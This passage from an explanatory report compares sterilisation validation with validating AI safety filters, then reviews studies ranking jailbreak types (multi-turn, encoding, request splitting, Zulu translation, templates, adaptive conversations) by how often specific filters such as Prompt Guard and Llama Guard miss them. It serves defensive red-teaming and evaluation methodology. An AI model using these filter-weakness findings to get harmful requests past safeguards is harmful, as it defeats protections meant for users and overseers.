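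- Put *P. domesticum* and any other organism found in that count onto test products, and place these where the load is hardest to sterilise.
- Keep using the ordinary biological indicators as well.
- Test some sterilised cotton for sterility from time to time, which FDA does not normally ask for when a process is properly validated.

The FDA had also found that some slow-growing organisms on irradiated cotton appeared only when laboratories extended the usual 14-day incubation to as long as 30 days, so a 14-day test would have missed them. A judge that reads only the model's first reply similarly misses harmful content that builds up over later turns.

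Companies still manage this mould separately. In September 2022 the device maker Teleflex recalled 1,000 surgical sponges because some lots had not received the irradiation meant to eliminate it, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0772-2023 Class II Ongoing* (2023), a copy of FDA's recall record.

### Ultraviolet light and chlorine reverse the order

The ultraviolet doses that US regulators publish for treating drinking water show a reversal in which organisms are most resistant. eCFR's *§ 141.720 Inactivation toolbox components*, part of the US federal regulations, gives a water company credit for a 4-log (99.99%) reduction of *Cryptosporidium*, a waterborne parasite that causes diarrhoea, at a dose of 22 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). The same credit for viruses requires 186 mJ/cm². Even the smallest virus credit in the table, 0.5-log, requires 39 mJ/cm², so a company that delivers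 22 mJ/cm² cannot claim to have inactivated even 68% of the viruses.

Operators measure chlorine exposure as CT, the concentration in milligrams per litre multiplied by the contact time in minutes. CDC recommends a CT of 15,300 for a 3-log reduction of *Cryptosporidium* in swimming pools (Murphy, Arrowood and colleagues, 2015, *Effect of Cyanuric Acid on the Inactivation of Cryptosporidium parvum*). At 20 milligrams per litre, that takes 12 hours and 45 minutes. At the same temperature, viruses require a CT of 1 for a 3-log reduction and 2 for a 4-log reduction, according to US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) figures reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Appendix B*.

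| Organism | Ultraviolet dose for 4-log | Chlorine CT for 3-log at 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| *Cryptosporidium* | 22 mJ/cm² | 15,300 mg·min/L |
| Viruses | 186 mJ/cm² | 1 mg·min/L |

It takes over eight times as much ultraviolet to inactivate viruses as *Cryptosporidium*, but about 15,000 times as much chlorine to inactivate *Cryptosporidium* as viruses. The exact chlorine ratio is uncertain because the virus figure is a round number and the pool recommendation seems to include a margin. Murphy and colleagues needed an average CT of only 10,500 in their experiments at 20 milligrams per litre. Neither uncertainty is nearly large enough to change which organism is more resistant to chlorine.

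A company that validated its chlorine treatment with viruses alone would leave almost all of the *Cryptosporidium* alive. If the reduction is proportional to CT, a CT of 2, which reduces viruses by 4 logs, reduces *Cryptosporidium* by about 0.0004 logs, killing about 900 of every million oocysts.

Viruses also differ from one another in what they resist. EPA (2022) names adenovirus as particularly hard to inactivate with ultraviolet light, and *Inadequately Treated Wastewater as a Source of Human Enteric Viruses* reports that gut adenoviruses resist it more than bacterial spores do. But chlorine inactivates adenovirus easily. In *Recombinant adenovirus as a model*, a CT of about 0.07 to 0.14 achieved a 4-log reduction in samples from two treatment plants.

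Two organisms can be equally resistant to one treatment but differ greatly in their resistance to another. *Giardia*, another waterborne parasite, needs the same 22 mJ/cm² of ultraviolet as *Cryptosporidium* for a 4-log credit. With chlorine, EPA's tables give a CT of 134 for a 3-log reduction of *Giardia* at 10 °C and a typical pH and chlorine concentration. *Cryptosporidium* needs more than a hundred times that, even in warmer water, where chlorine works better. The required CT also depends on the chemical. At 25 °C, a 3-log reduction of *Cryptosporidium* takes a CT of 226 with chlorine dioxide and 7.4 with ozone.

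Laboratories test water for *E. coli* as a sign of sewage, but this bacterium has very little resistance to chlorine. *The efficacy of current treatment processes* gives a CT of about 0.14 for a 3-log reduction of one strain, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the figure for *Cryptosporidium*. The wastewater review describes tests in which chlorine reduced *E. coli* and another sewage bacterium by more than 5 logs but reduced MS2, a virus that infects bacteria, by at most 1 log. Finding no *E. coli* in chlorinated water is therefore weak evidence that the chlorine has inactivated viruses, and almost no evidence that it has inactivated *Cryptosporidium*.

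#### Using both treatments

Many water companies use ultraviolet against the two parasites and chlorine against viruses. An ultraviolet dose of 22 mJ/cm² reduces *Cryptosporidium* by 4 logs, and chlorine at a CT of 2 then reduces viruses by 4 logs. This works because the organisms that resist one treatment are vulnerable to the other. An organism fairly resistant to both would be the most likely to survive, like attack R in the earlier example of two filters in series.

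Some viruses may resist chlorine more than the official figures suggest. The chlorine table for viruses is based on the hepatitis A virus, which is not the hardest to inactivate. In *Online Presentation of the Results of a Linear Mixed Model*, a statistical model fitted to published data predicts that at 20 °C, the CT that US rules require would not achieve a 4-log reduction for at least 10 of 82 viruses. If one of these viruses also resists ultraviolet, it would be a better test of the combined treatment than adenovirus or *Cryptosporidium*.

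The dose needed also depends on what else is in the water. Many pool operators add cyanuric acid, which protects chlorine from sunlight but weakens it as a disinfectant. Without cyanuric acid, Murphy and colleagues' results imply a CT of about 3,500 for each tenfold reduction of *Cryptosporidium* at 20 milligrams of chlorine per litre. With 48 milligrams of cyanuric acid per litre, they needed an average of 76,500, about 22 times as much. US guidance for pools allows up to 100 milligrams per litre. An operator who applied the clean-water figure to such a pool would use far too small a dose, even though the figure came from tests on the right organism with the right chemical.

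#### A test organism that does not have to be the hardest

Engineers who validate ultraviolet reactors use a test organism to measure the dose the reactor delivers, so it doesn't need to be the hardest organism to inactivate. They often use MS2, a virus that can take the place of a dangerous pathogen in the test. A laboratory first measures how many MS2 viruses survive each ultraviolet dose under a standard lamp. The engineers then run MS2 through the full-size reactor, count the survivors and use the laboratory results to infer the dose.

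If the laboratory finds that each 20 mJ/cm² reduces MS2 by one log, and the reactor achieves 2.5 logs, then the reactor delivered 50 mJ/cm². According to the US table, that dose is more than enough for a 4-log reduction of *Cryptosporidium* but only enough for a 0.5-log reduction of viruses. The test organism is used to measure the dose, and separate measurements on each group of organisms show that dose's effect on the group.

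This method needs a dose scale that applies to every organism, and safety filters have no equivalent scale across attacks. A 2% miss rate on encoded requests can't be converted into a miss rate on requests spread over several turns. A tester who wants to use an easier attack to estimate the miss rate on a harder one first has to show that the two rates rise and fall together.

### Small bacteria and membrane filters

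Heat and radiation damage some liquid drugs, so manufacturers sterilise these drugs by pushing them through a membrane with tiny pores. Until the 1960s the usual pore size was 0.45 micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). Researchers then found a small bacterium, now called *Brevundimonas diminuta*, that could pass through these membranes. Taylor, Morris and colleagues report in *Bacterial Retention during Filtration of a Live Attenuated Virus Vaccine* that this discovery led manufacturers to adopt pores of 0.2 or 0.22 micron, and *B. diminuta* became the standard test organism. In their control experiment, a 0.45-micron membrane let through about 10% of the bacteria, only a 1-log reduction.

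A standard test applies at least ten million *B. diminuta* to each square centimetre of membrane, and the liquid that comes out has to be sterile. The large number makes the test sensitive to a few oversized pores. The size of the bacteria also depends on how they are grown. When Taylor and colleagues moved the bacteria to a nutrient-poor broth, as the standard requires, their average length fell from 1.2 to 0.6 micron and their width from 0.4 to 0.3 micron. A laboratory that skipped this step would be using the right species, but its cells would be larger and easier to filter out.

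In 1999 researchers reported that another bacterium, *Ralstonia pickettii*, had passed through some 0.2-micron and 0.22-micron membranes under conditions that simulated drug filling. After 24 hours in the drug solution, the cells' average length had fallen from 1.25 to 0.84 microns, and about 35% of the cells were smaller than any cell at the start. The researchers then changed the species and the liquid one at a time.

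| Test organism | Liquid | Result on 0.2-micron and 0.22-micron membranes |
|---|---|---|
| *R. pickettii* | Drug solution | Passed through some membranes |
| *R. pickettii* | Standard test broth | None passed |
| *B. diminuta* | Drug solution | None passed |

The breakthrough needed both the unusual species, *R. pickettii*, and the unusual liquid, the drug. Testing *R. pickettii* in the standard broth or *B. diminuta* in the drug would have missed it. Similarly, a filter may miss an attack type inside a company's product even though it stops that type in a bare test conversation and stops every other type inside the product. Varying the attack and the setting separately doesn't rule out such a failure.

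ASTM International, the standards body that publishes the *B. diminuta* test, acknowledges this limit in its *Standard Test Method for Determining Bacterial Retention of Membrane Filters* (F838, 2020). It warns that other species may be the worst case for penetrating a membrane, and that the test gives no assurance that the membrane retains them completely. It also calls for further process-specific studies, in which the manufacturer should use the product itself, or a substitute for it, as the liquid. Another response is to use a finer membrane. In the *R. pickettii* experiments, 0.1-micron membranes consistently produced a sterile liquid under the conditions in which membranes with larger pores had failed.

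Breakthroughs are uncommon, and the liquid seems to play a large part in them. Taylor and colleagues cite a review of more than 1,000 failed membrane validations, in which 92% of the failures involved liquids with low surface tension, often caused by detergent-like ingredients. Yet no *B. diminuta* got through the membrane in their own tests with three such ingredients, or in others with sugar and salt. They tested only one brand of membrane, which has two layers, so the result is stronger evidence for that membrane than against the review. It does show that a known risk factor doesn't always cause a failure, which is one reason ASTM asks for tests on the actual process.

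### Suspended cells and biofilm

A single strain's resistance can also change with how it grows. The bacterium *Mycobacterium chimaera* contaminated heater-cooler units, which regulate the temperature of a patient's blood during heart surgery, and some units spread it into the air of operating theatres. By 2018 investigators had linked more than 140 patients worldwide to the outbreak, and about half of them had died. The bacteria came back despite new disinfection instructions, intensive cleaning and replacement of tubes.

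Laboratories commonly test disinfectants on cells floating freely in liquid, but inside the machines, *M. chimaera* grows as biofilm, a layer of cells attached to a surface and embedded in slime they produce. *Biofilm formation by the global outbreak strain of Mycobacterium chimaera* (Oschmann, Konrat and colleagues, 2025) compared the two forms. The researchers grew biofilm on porous glass beads for 21 days, until each bead held about 100 million bacteria, then exposed the beads and free-floating cells to disinfectants for an hour at 20 °C. They counted a disinfectant as effective if it achieved at least a 4-log reduction.

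| Strain | 0.1% peracetic acid on suspended cells | 0.1% peracetic acid on biofilm | Lowest effective chlorine level, suspended cells | Lowest effective chlorine level, biofilm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak strain | Effective | Not effective | None up to 5% | None up to 5% |
| Unrelated strain from a heater-cooler unit | Effective | Effective | 5% | 5% |
| Unrelated strain from a patient's airways | Effective | Effective | None up to 5% | 3% |

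Peracetic acid at 0.1% passed the suspension test on all three strains, including the one that caused the outbreak. But that strain's biofilm survived 0.1% and needed 0.5%. Of the tests on these three strains, only one on the outbreak strain's biofilm would have revealed the problem.

Biofilm was harder to kill than suspended cells for every strain treated with peracetic acid, but chlorine reversed the order. At chlorine concentrations of 1% to 3%, suspended cells of all three strains survived significantly better than biofilm. Oschmann and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that oxygen may be the cause. Cells deep in a biofilm get little oxygen, and earlier work on a related species found that cells grown with less oxygen were more vulnerable to chlorine. The suspended cells came from plates with a good supply of air, so the difference could come partly from how the laboratory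 grew them. The reversal needs confirming because the study tested only three strains, each grown without other species.

In a separate test, Oschmann and colleagues treated biofilm of the outbreak strain for ten minutes once a week, the schedule hospitals use to disinfect the machines. The recommended 0.1% peracetic acid reduced the biofilm by about 1.5 logs in the first week, and the reduction never reached 4 logs. Only 0.5% peracetic acid brought the biofilm below the detection limit. That concentration could damage the machines, so they also suggest sealing the ventilation system, replacing the water with a glycol-based fluid and preventing contamination at the factory.

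The chlorine result also gives filter testers a reason to measure an attack type in its short, plain form, even when the same attack looks harder to stop inside a long conversation or a document.

### The dispute over overkill

All these failures came from an indicator or test that was too easy in some respect. Critics of the overkill method object to the opposite problem: manufacturers often choose an indicator far harder to kill than anything on the product, then damage the product in order to kill the indicator. In *Kill the Bioburden, Not the Biological Indicator* (BioPharm International, 2017), J. Agalloco argues that the chance of a living organism remaining should be calculated from the bioburden's numbers and resistance instead of the indicator's, because patients receive the product with its bioburden, while in most cases nobody uses the materials from the validation run.

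Agalloco's example is a product with 100 organisms that have a D-value of 0.0003 minutes at 100 °C. Three minutes at that temperature is 10,000 D-values, nominally a 10,000-log reduction. No experiment can check the formula that far, but the process clearly kills these organisms with an enormous margin. The same three minutes would hardly affect *Geobacillus stearothermophilus*, the usual indicator for steam. Its D-value is 1.5 minutes at 121 °C, which corresponds to about 190 minutes at 100 °C using the conventional z-value of 10 °C, so 96% of its spores would survive.

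By the same numbers, if a single spore as tough as *G. stearothermophilus* gets onto a unit, the gentler process will almost certainly leave that unit non-sterile. The manufacturer can therefore rely on this process only if it knows that such spores are extremely rare on the product.

Agalloco would keep biological indicators but use them to measure the process, much as engineers use MS2 in an ultraviolet reactor. The manufacturer would first set the exposure from the bioburden, adding a margin by assuming more organisms or more resistant ones, and then pick an indicator that the process should kill only partly. A partial kill would show that the indicator was resistant enough to test the process.

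For example, a manufacturer might run a cycle of 8 minutes at 121 °C with a million spores that have a D-value of 1.5 minutes. The expected number of survivors is about five. If the laboratory counts roughly that many, the cycle delivered the intended exposure. A product with 100 organisms and a D-value of 0.5 minutes then has a 16-log reduction and a one in 100 trillion chance of carrying a survivor. The overkill cycle for the same spores takes 18 minutes, which gives this product no useful benefit and may harm it.

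Defenders of overkill answer that it removes the need to know the bioburden, so a manufacturer can tolerate a bad batch of raw material. Agalloco concedes that killing the indicator is safe, but objects to the longer cycles, the harm to the product and the trouble at revalidation when a new lot of spores is more resistant than the last.

The cotton recalls count against the strongest version of the defence. Overkill lets a manufacturer ignore the number of organisms on a product, within limits, but it lets them ignore the organisms' resistance only if the indicator is tougher than all of them. *P. domesticum* was tougher than the indicator in ethylene oxide, and a manufacturer could find that out only by examining what was on the cotton. But the recalls don't support a purely bioburden-based method either. If a manufacturer had set a gentle cycle using clean cotton, then changed supplier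 without counting moulds, they would have had less margin against *P. domesticum* than with overkill. Overkill makes the most sense where the product can withstand it and the bioburden is hard to monitor. For a fragile product with a well-controlled supply, the critics have the better argument.

The owner of a safety filter faces a similar choice, where false refusals are the equivalent of damage to the product. Suppose lowering the threshold cuts the miss rate on the hardest attack type from 5% to 1% but raises false refusals from 0.5% to 3%. With a million harmless requests a day, the filter blocks 25,000 more of them. If attackers make only 20 attempts of that type a day, the expected number of successes falls from 1 to 0.2. By Agalloco's reasoning this is a bad choice, since the filter would be set for an attack that hardly anyone uses.

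Attackers, however, look for whatever gets through, whereas microbes do not choose a product because its steriliser is weak against them. If word spreads that this attack type works one time in twenty, attempts could rise from 20 a day to 20,000. The old threshold would then let through 1,000 a day and the lower one 200. Last month's attack count is therefore a less reliable basis for setting a filter than last month's microbe count is for setting a steriliser.

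## Measuring whether attack types have a stable order of difficulty

To find out whether attack types keep the same order of difficulty from one filter to the next, a tester has to run several types against several filters and compare the rankings.

### The table and the reversal test

The tester starts with one set of harmful requests and writes each request in every attack form, including the plain form with no jailbreak. Reusing the same requests keeps differences in topic from affecting the comparison. Each filter runs at the threshold it uses in deployment, and the results go in a table where each cell holds one filter's miss rate on one attack type.

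In this invented example, three filters each face 200 attempts of five attack types. The number in brackets is the type's rank, where 1 is the hardest to stop.

| Attack type | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several turns | 35% (1) | 25% (1) | 28% (1) |
| Encoding | 30% (2) | 5% (5) | 22% (2) |
| Rewording | 12% (3) | 15% (2) | 8% (3) |
| Machine-generated strings | 8% (4) | 10% (3) | 1% (5) |
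| Role-play | 4% (5) | 6% (4) | 2% (4) |

Every miss rate carries sampling error. If a filter misses a share p of n attempts, the Wilson method gives the 95% interval

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Filter B missed 10 of 200 encoded attempts, so the interval for its miss rate runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. It missed 30 reworded attempts, which gives an interval from 10.7% to 20.6%. The method also works when a filter misses nothing. With zero misses in 200 attempts, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.9%.

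Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two filters agree on the order. If d is the difference between an attack type's two ranks and k is the number of types, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the attack types have the same order of difficulty for both filters, and −1 means the order is exactly reversed. Here ρ is 0.9 for filters A and C, 0.4 for A and B, and 0.3 for B and C.

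Finally, the tester lists every pair of attack types whose order of difficulty reverses between two filters, and checks whether sampling error could explain the reversal. For each filter, the tester divides the gap between the two miss rates by its standard error, √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n). A reversal is convincing only if the gap is large relative to its standard error on *both* filters.

| Pair that changes places | Filters | Gap on the first, in standard errors | Gap on the second |
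|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, rewording | A and B | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Encoding, rewording | C and B | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Encoding, machine strings | A and B | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Encoding, machine strings | C and B | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Encoding, role-play | A and B | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| Encoding, role-play | C and B | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| Machine strings, role-play | A and C | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Machine strings, role-play | B and C | 1.5 | 0.8 |

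The usual cut-off of about two standard errors is too lenient here, because ten pairs of attack types on three filters make 30 comparisons, and some will exceed it by chance. Requiring three standard errors keeps the chance of even one false reversal below about 5%. Only two of the eight apparent reversals, both between encoding and rewording, meet this stricter cut-off. Machine-generated strings may well also be harder than encoding for filter B to stop, but a difference between true rates of 5% and 10% would need roughly 500 attempts of each type to reach three standard errors.

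The standard error also assumes that attempts are independent. If the 200 attempts are 20 requests with ten variants each, the variants of one request will tend to pass or fail together. For n attempts, with m variants per request and a correlation r between them, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)r). With ten variants and a correlation of 0.3, 200 attempts give about as much information as 54 independent ones. Using more requests with fewer variants of each would give a better estimate from the same number of attempts.

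For hardest-case testing, the top of the ranking matters more than the overall correlation. Attacks over several turns are the hardest to stop for both filters B and C, though the two filters' rankings otherwise have little in common. The rankings for A and C have a correlation of 0.9 because they differ only in the order of the two easiest types, but swapping the two hardest types instead would have given the same figure. On filter A, attacks over several turns led encoding by five points, but the 95% interval runs from −4 to 14. Encoding may therefore be the harder type, so a careful tester would keep both.

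### Attack success with and without filters

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine language models, using 160 forbidden questions in 16 categories. Without added defences, an attack that uses automated search to refine a hand-written template ranked first or tied for first on seven of the nine models, and it succeeded 87% of the time on average. Based on those results alone, a tester could have been fairly confident in choosing it as the hardest case.

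They then added eight defences, most of them filters, and reran 16 of the attacks. With Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, the template search never succeeded. Two attacks that had succeeded less often than the template search without the filter, at 63% and 65%, still succeeded 57% and 59% of the time with it. The template search remained the strongest attack against only three of the eight defences.

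These are attack success rates, which depend on both how often the filter misses an attack and how often the model refuses. Dividing the success rate with a filter by the rate without it gives a rough miss rate for attempts that would have worked without the filter.

| Attack type | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template refined by search | 100% | 0% | 11% |
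| Request split into innocent-looking parts | 100% | 90% | 65% |
| Prompt that another model keeps revising | 100% | 91% | 58% |
| Translation into Zulu | 13% | 97% | 80% |
| Machine-generated strings | 16% | 21% | 30% |

The perplexity filter lets every template attack through and stops most Zulu attacks. Prompt Guard does the opposite. Chu and colleagues suggest that attacks built from a fixed set of templates resemble one another, so a classifier can learn to recognise them, while attacks that start from scratch are more varied.

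The attack that splits a request into parts would have been a better hardest case for Chu and colleagues' study. It was not the strongest attack when there was no defence, but against each of the eight defences, no other attack succeeded more than about 1.4 times as often. A tester could therefore have multiplied its success rate by about 1.4 to estimate an upper limit for the other attacks in the study. No multiplier would have worked for the template search, because its success rate under Prompt Guard was zero. The factor of 1.4 is valid only for those defences and attacks, and the study did not test conversations of several turns.

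The topic of the request can also change the order of difficulty. On Llama 3.1, the template search succeeded on every question in several milder categories but on none of the ten about terrorism. Translation into Zulu worked four times out of ten on the terrorism questions. Chu and colleagues suspect that the model reacts to particular English phrases, which the template keeps and translation removes.

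*PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger framework with 19 attack methods and 12 defences, and benchmarks nine of the defences on 49 models. It describes a clear hierarchy of attacks, which its results at first appear to support. An attack based on random search had the highest success rate without a defence, at 35%, and remained the most successful under seven of the nine defences.

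The exceptions are two defences that reword prompts before the model reads them. Against the simpler one, random search succeeded only 5% of the time, while an attack that is itself a simple rewording had the highest success rate, 15%. Across the 20 attack variants in the results, the rank correlation between undefended and defended success rates is only about 0.48.

For the perplexity filter, the same correlation is about 0.94, but this is not strong evidence of a stable order because the filter stopped very little. The order of attack success rates mostly reflected how well the attacks worked on the undefended models. Success rates can therefore agree across weak filters without showing that the same attacks are hard for each filter to stop.

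The order of difficulty also changes with the model. Random search had the highest average success rate, 24%, but it never succeeded against the three versions of GPT-4o. The simple rewording succeeded against them 10%, 16% and 18% of the time.

### Miss rates for 13 filter set-ups

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they report each filter's miss rate (how often it let an attack pass) as well as how often the attack succeeded. They tested 13 filter set-ups against nine attacks, with 100 to 1,000 attempts per attack. The table shows miss rates for four filters that act before the model answers. GradSafe analyzes gradients, which are used to adjust a model's parameters in training, while the other three classify the text of the prompt.

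| Attack type | GradSafe | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online | 60% | 0% | 56% | 3% |
| Machine-generated strings | 77% | 8% | 39% | 2% |
| Readable prompts evolved by software | 4% | 42% | 48% | 2% |
| Prompts that another model keeps revising | 58% | 94% | 46% | 6% |
| Automated variations on human templates | 58% | 0% | 68% | 0% |
| Requests split into parts | 42% | 94% | 84% | 50% |
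| Requests in Bengali | 92% | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Scripted conversations | 86% | 99.5% | 97% | 76% |
| Adaptive conversations | 99% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

GradSafe missed 77% of the machine-generated strings and 4% of the evolved prompts. Prompt Guard missed 8% of the strings and 42% of the prompts. With 100 attempts of each type, the gap between the two miss rates is about 16 standard errors on GradSafe and 6 on Prompt Guard, so sampling error cannot explain the reversal in difficulty.

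The rank correlations among these four filters range from 0.56 to 0.92, which suggests a moderately stable order. Much of the agreement comes from the attacks in the last three rows, which are hard for every filter. The correlation between GradSafe and Prompt Guard is 0.57 across all nine attacks but −0.51 across the first six. A tester should recompute the correlation without the easiest and hardest attack types before concluding that the order of the rest is stable.

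Adaptive conversations, in the last row, are the best candidate for an attack that is hardest for every filter. In these conversations, several cooperating models plan an approach over many turns and revise it as they go. This attack had the highest miss rate, or tied for it, on all 13 set-ups. But its lowest miss rate was 71%, so no filter came close to stopping it. A validation depends on how attacks rank in difficulty against strong filters, and these results cannot show whether this attack would still be the hardest for a filter that stopped 99% of such conversations. Because the attack adapts to the filter it faces, its ranking is probably more stable than that of a fixed set of prompts.

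Three of the 13 set-ups check the model's answer. Their published miss rates equal the attack success rates in every cell, so Wang and colleagues seem to have divided by all attempts instead of by harmful answers. The choice can change the order of difficulty. Without a filter, the model gave harmful answers to 14 of 315 requests in Bengali and 136 of 600 scripted conversations. With WildGuard checking the answers, 11 and 89 got through. Scripted conversations therefore have the higher miss rate when dividing by all attempts (15% against 3%), but Bengali requests have the higher rate when dividing by harmful answers (79% against 65%).

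| Denominator | Requests in Bengali | Scripted conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 3.5% | 14.8% |
| Harmful answers | 79% | 65% |

Scripted conversations look four times as hard by one measure and somewhat easier by the other. Fourteen harmful answers are too few to show which type is harder for WildGuard, and the calculation assumes that the model would have given the same answers in both runs. Ranking attacks on an output filter requires enough harmful answers to each type of attack, which may mean testing with a more compliant model.

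Wang and colleagues also tested the filters that are language models against 203 prompt injections, which are texts that try to replace a model's instructions with the attacker's. The filters continued their task despite the injections, but were only modestly good at blocking them. A ranking of jailbreaks therefore should not be applied to injections without a separate test.

All of these studies used automated or prewritten attacks. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, found that human testers working over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated single-turn attacks beat less than 10% of the time.

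### One filter's order, and whether others share it

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter that keeps learning after deployment. Before introducing it, the paper tests an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on 400 prompts, made up of 100 plain harmful requests and the same requests rewritten in three ways.

| Form of the request | Blocked | Miss rate | 95% interval for the miss rate |
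|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72% | 28% | 20–37% |
| Template | 50% | 50% | 40–60% |
| Code | 20% | 80% | 71–87% |
| Encoding | 12% | 88% | 80–93% |

The jumps from plain to template and from template to code are clearly larger than sampling error. The gap between code and encoding is not, if the two sets of results are treated as independent. But each encoded prompt has a counterpart in code made from the same request, so comparing the pairs can give a more precise answer. If the filter missed eight requests only in encoded form and none only in code form, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If it missed 18 only in encoded form and 10 only in code form, the gap would still be eight points, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about 19% of the time. Testers should therefore publish the result for every request along with the totals.

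Other filters share only parts of this order. In the results of Chu and colleagues, Prompt Guard stopped all three role-play templates and no encoded requests, so encoding was harder than templates for this filter too. The perplexity filter stopped neither. For Llama Guard 3, the rough miss rate was about 19% on encoded requests and 14%, 35% and 53% on the templates, which makes encoding the second easiest of the four to stop. This contradicts the measurement by Yang and colleagues, but they counted every encoded request, while the 19% figure includes only those that would have drawn a harmful answer.

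Encoded requests succeeded 49% of the time on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 and at most 15% on the other seven models, several of which presumably could not decode the text. Missing an encoded request does little harm if the model behind the filter cannot read it. But today's models are far more capable than most of those nine, so a tester cannot dismiss encoded requests because older models failed to understand them.

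### Do different attacks succeed for the same reason?

A common order of difficulty would be more plausible if all jailbreaks worked through one mechanism. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) looked for such a mechanism in 10,800 jailbreak attempts, which applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They ran the attempts on five open models and trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's internal activity whether an attempt would succeed.

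On attack methods they had seen in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time for every model, and over 80% for three of them. For each of the ten most successful methods, Kirch and colleagues then trained probes without that method and tested them on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and often below chance. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training, where the probes transferred better.

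This suggests that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt, so training a filter to catch one may do little to help it catch another. That alone does not rule out a stable order, since attacks could work in unrelated ways and still rank the same on every filter. But four different methods ranked first across the five models, with success rates from 14% to over 90%.

One of the four winners, a widely shared role-play template, had very different success rates in different studies. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, it succeeded 40% of the time for Kirch and colleagues, never for Chu and colleagues, and 26% of the time for Shen and colleagues, whose figure averages runs with and without defences. The studies used different requests, settings and judges, so any ranking of attacks should come from one experiment that tests them all in the same way, not from results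 combined across studies.

### Evidence for a common order

Some results point the other way. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) studied whether tests that need little compute can predict how a model will do on tests that need much more. Their largest test combined six attack methods, which together produced 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. They counted the attack on a request as successful if any of its prompts worked. The smallest test was to ask the plain question once.

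Plain questions and the full set of attacks ranked 33 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The plain question took about one second of computing per request, and the full set of attacks took about 29 minutes. Plain questions succeeded less than 5% of the time on most models, but the small differences between models were enough to predict the order, provided the testers used at least 50 requests.

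This is strong evidence for a common order of models, which differs from a common order of attacks. A hypothetical example with two filters and two attacks shows that one can exist without the other.

| | Miss rate on attack X | Miss rate on attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 40% | 30% |
| Filter 2 | 10% | 20% |

Filter 2 is stronger than filter 1 against both attacks. But X is harder for filter 1 to stop, while Y is harder for filter 2. Beyer and colleagues compared the rows of such a table, whereas a hardest-case test depends on comparing the columns. Their method could help a company choose among several models, but it cannot show which attack to use as the hardest case. They also studied the models' own refusals, without a separate filter.

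Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ranked attackers in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*. They removed the safety training from 22 language models, told them to jailbreak other models, and tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target. Attackers with higher scores on a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark succeeded more often, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

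The study used two attack methods, one within a single turn and one over several turns, and kept only the better result for each pair, so it does not rank the methods by difficulty. It does support the narrower claim that, within one attack type, the version written by the most capable attacker is probably the hardest to stop. A challenge set written by a weak model could therefore make a filter look better than it is. Testers comparing two attack types should also use the same attacking model for both, or they may measure the difference between the attackers instead.

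The third piece of evidence comes from models that read images as well as text, which often comply with a harmful request when it includes an image. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's internal activity over requests it refused and over requests it answered, and called the difference between the two averages the jailbreak direction. They computed nine of these directions, from three datasets with three kinds of image each. Every pair had a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the two directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

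They then built a defence that removes the part of an image's effect along this direction. They estimated the direction from 100 examples in one dataset, and the defence also worked on other data. On one model, the attack success rate fell from 81% to 12% on a second dataset, and from 76% to 11% on images optimised to break the model.

A single scale of difficulty would need roughly this kind of shared direction, since attacks could then be ranked by how far they push along it. But adding a picture is arguably one attack type with many variants, so a common mechanism is less surprising here than it would be across the 35 methods that Kirch and colleagues tested. The defence does not cover text-only attacks. With the defence in place, the order of difficulty still differed between models. On two datasets where the harmful part of the request appears only in the image, the attack success rates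 were 35% and 19% on one model and 4% and 13% on another.

### Judging difficulty by eye

Testers often have to decide which attacks to try before they have any measurements. The attacks that look most confusing to a person may not be the hardest for a filter to stop. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gives some evidence that people misjudge what is difficult for models, although it measures capability and not filtering. It analyses 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models at 522 tasks that call for intuitive visual judgement. If every model tried every task, the failure rate was about 68%. Over half of the failures came from misreading what was plainly in the picture, such as which way something faced. Only 5% came from abstract reasoning, which many people would have expected to be the more common cause.

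The models resembled one another in how they failed. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Results from several models may therefore predict the next model's results better than a person's intuition does.

Sometimes, though, the types of question that are harder for people are also harder for models. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, people answered 87% of questions about relative position correctly but only 71% of those about whether objects were within a given distance. GPT-6 Astra also scored lower on the distance questions, but the drop was smaller, from 94% to 86%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Testers can use a person's guess about which attack is hardest to choose what to test first, but they should not rely on it to leave attacks out.

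## Using one hardest challenge: red teaming for universal jailbreaks

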